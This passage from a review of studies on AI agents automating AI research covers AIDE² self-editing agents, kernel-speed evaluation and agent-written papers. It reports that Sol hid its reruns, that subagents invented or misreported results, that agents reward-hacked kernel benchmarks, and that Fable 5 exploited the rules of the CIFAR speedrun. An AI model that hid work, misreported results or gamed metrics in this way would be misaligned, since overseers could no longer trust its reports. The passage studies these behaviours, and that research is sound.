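The two studies conflict on whether agents report their results honestly. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to misrepresent results, and the main agent caught five cases in which a subagent invented or misreported something. Sol, which took part in both studies, hid its reruns in Epoch AI's study, but in the other it registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. The tasks may explain the difference. Epoch AI asked for a method that beat a baseline, so a model without one had an incentive to inflate its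 score. Kirgis and colleagues asked for a research paper, which can report that an idea failed.

### Agents that rewrite an agent's code

Weco AI, the company behind AIDE, has had more success with a problem that has a clear score. Its system AIDE² uses one agent to improve the code of another. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, started from a stripped-down version of AIDE. An outer agent proposes a change to this agent's code. The system then runs the changed agent on a set of tasks and gives it the grade

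*g*(*a*) = (1/*T*) Σ *r*ₜ(*x̂*ₜ),

where *T* is the number of tasks, *x̂*ₜ is the program that agent *a* submits for task *t*, and *r*ₜ is that program's score on data the agent never sees. If the grade beats the previous best, the changed agent becomes the starting point for the next change. Every version gets the same amount of money per task, so it can't win by spending more.

In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 changes and the system accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 of Weco's own production agent, which people had developed over two years. In two other complete runs, the system accepted two and four changes.

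Some of that rise could be luck, so Srikanth and colleagues also tested the agents on four benchmarks that had not been used in the selection. These were 22 MLE-bench competitions, the 18 research problems of FML-bench, ten programming contests that reward progressively better solutions, and a task to improve the core of a physics-based weather model.

The final agent matched or beat the production agent on all four. The weather result is the most striking because no similar task had been used for selection, though it is only one task. The final agent arrived at the same family of changes to the model's numerical methods in all three runs, while the production agent came close in at most one. An earlier version, accepted at step 47, did better than the final one on MLE-bench and the weather task.

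The changes are similar to ones in earlier agents. The original agent always tried to improve its highest-scoring program. The final version divides its attempts among five strategies, such as rewriting aggressively or combining several models, and chooses between them mostly with an upper-confidence-bound rule. Every five steps, it continues the best program so far under a different strategy. It also replaces the full history in the prompt with a short summary, which shortened prompts by a factor of about 7 on MLE-bench and about 50 on FML-bench.

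One change was meant to stop the agent from choosing a program that had scored well by luck, but it never affected the choice because its formula left the programs in the same order.

The title's "recursive self-improvement" only loosely describes the main run, in which Weco's production agent proposed every change and stayed the same throughout. The agent it edited got better at research tasks. Srikanth and colleagues then tested recursive improvement by putting the step-47 agent in charge of the editing. After three runs of 50 steps, it had produced agents with an average grade of 0.780, compared with 0.782 when the production agent did the editing. Three runs each are too few to tell whether one edits better than the other.

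The gains may also depend on the underlying model. All the edited agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a fairly cheap model. Brilliantov and colleagues found that elaborate harnesses added little once a strong model could run its own code, so a better harness might make less difference for such a model.

Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to improve their harness after the pilot runs. It made sweeping changes based on single examples, and none of the changes fixed the main problems. AIDE², by contrast, tested every proposed change on a whole set of tasks and rejected most of them. Its method works only where someone can provide a way to score the changes.

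### Speed in isolation and speed in training

Srikanth and colleagues also checked whether their agents' improvements were real, using a type of task not used in the selection. The agents had to write faster *kernels*, small programs that carry out one operation on a graphics processor. During the task, an agent received measurements of how much faster its kernel ran by itself. The researchers then put the kernel into a complete program for training a neural network and measured how much of the speedup remained. They used three networks: the language model GPT-2 and two image models.

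A kernel can perform well when tested alone but do little to speed up training. If an operation takes up a tenth of each training step, making it twice as fast shortens the step by only 5 percent. If the new kernel also requires the program to rearrange its data before and after the operation, training might become slower.

Srikanth and colleagues call it *reward hacking* when the measured score improves without a matching improvement in what the score is meant to represent. This definition doesn't require intent to cheat. They tested 38 combinations of kernel and training program. The rate of reward hacking was 55 percent for the original agent, 39 percent for both the step-47 agent and the production agent, and 32 percent for the final agent.

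The fall is encouraging because the grade didn't measure this behaviour. But 55, 39 and 32 percent of the 38 combinations are 21, 15 and 12, so the final agent did better than the production agent on a net of only three. The researchers also don't know which code changes caused the fall. One possible cause is an instruction, added to every prompt that asks for code, that the program will be evaluated on a private test and should work in general.

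Even for the final agent, almost a third of the combinations failed the check. Judging these agents by kernel speed alone would have overestimated them considerably. A validation score that is too high causes the same problem, except that kernel speed is an accurate measure of the wrong thing.

### A speed record, a trained model and an accepted paper

Agents have also improved on some well-known human results. In the CIFAR-10 speedrun, competitors train an image classifier to 94 percent accuracy as quickly as possible on one A100 processor. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Claude Fable 5 cut the record time by 7.6 percent, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 failed to improve on it. As the title suggests, some of Fable 5's apparent gain came from exploiting the rules. The result is still a real advance on a problem people had already worked on, and it suggests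 how much one generation of models can change performance.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, cautions that most benchmarks for improving training algorithms have no human baseline, or only one based on a short period of work, and that their problems are often simpler than those at the leading AI companies. An agent could do well on a textbook problem but be unable to improve an algorithm that experts have already optimised heavily.

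OpenAI's account of its own work may answer that objection. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol worked from a fairly vague prompt. Post-training comes after a model's initial training and shapes how it follows instructions and solves problems. If this account is accurate, an agent has done substantial work on a product that a leading company sells, which is a better test of usefulness than any benchmark here.

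It is harder to say how open-ended the work was. A company that has post-trained many models already has the methods, data and evaluations to do it again. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page safety document, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), doesn't mention Sol's contribution to Luna. The *System Card* states that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reaches the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. That rating is compatible with Sol's contribution, since a model could save researchers weeks on one job without being able to take over their work in general.

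The AI Scientist has come closest to carrying out the whole research process. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes how it proposes ideas, writes code, runs experiments, and writes and reviews its own papers. It can start from human-written templates or work without them. One of its papers passed the first round of peer review at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference.

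The workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions, and Kirgis and colleagues note that the developers entered three papers, one of which scored above the threshold. The developers withdrew that paper, as agreed in advance. If each paper had only a 30 percent chance of scoring above the threshold, the chance of at least one success in three would be 1 − 0.7³, or 66 percent. The result therefore shows that an agent can write a paper good enough for a workshop, but not that it can do so regularly.

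Peer review is also a noisy test. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results suggested that a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers the first accepted. A system called Zochi had a paper accepted at the main ACL 2025 conference, a harder target, though people helped with the manuscript and the replies to reviewers.

### Other explanations for the low scores

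With only two research questions, the two rejections alone barely narrow down the agent's true success rate. An agent that succeeded on 78 percent of such questions would still fail both 5 percent of the time (0.22² ≈ 0.05). The other samples are also small, since Epoch AI tested only one discovery and ResearchGym has only five problems. The logs are more informative than the number of cases suggests, because the two main runs, two earlier pilots and the run with Sol all went wrong in similar ways. But all five runs used the same two questions, and the results might have been different on questions that need less creativity.

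The human reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues may also have been unfair, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the same questions in their own way. The study's core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. But the AI reviewers had no preferred answer to defend, and they raised many of the same objections. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if they had also accepted some good papers, since a reviewer that rejects everything will agree with every rejection. A better check would be to have the human reviewers judge the agent's paper alongside one by a human newcomer to the topic, without knowing which was which.

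Subjective judgement can't fully explain the poor results, because agents also did badly when ResearchGym and Epoch AI measured performance with programs.

The age of the models is a more serious concern. Opus 4.8, Sol and Fable 5 have all been overtaken since the summer of 2026, and the CIFAR record shows how quickly agents can start succeeding at a task they used to fail. Kirgis and colleagues say they didn't use Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research. If Epoch AI tested that limited version, the 2 percent result may understate what the underlying model could do.

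The evidence on the newest models is only indirect. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. This work has something in common with the open-ended tests, but it is a different job from inventing a training method. To find out whether the newest models still give up too early, researchers would have to repeat the original shadow evaluations with new unpublished papers.

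Tight budgets probably explain some of the low benchmark scores. An MLRC-Bench attempt with five hours and $2 leaves little time or money to try a second idea. *InnovatorBench*, another test of AI research, found that agents needed more than 11 hours to reach their best results. In ResearchGym, however, progress levelled off after about nine hours.

Budgets explain much less of the result in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. The Opus agents finished with hours to spare and more than half of their money left. Sol ran out of money with almost 100 hours left, but more would have helped only if it had stopped spending most of its budget on early hypotheses, and even then only might have. However, the original researchers had months and far more computing power. A human researcher with no background in the topic would quite possibly also have failed to write an acceptable paper in six days.

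Most of these studies did not compare agents with human experts on the same problems. In the one that did, which came out ahead depended on the time allowed. METR gave agents and human experts the same research-engineering problems in an early test with models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents were ahead after two hours, but the humans were ahead after eight and still improving quickly. The agents submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast as the humans, but most were no better than the solution they had started from.
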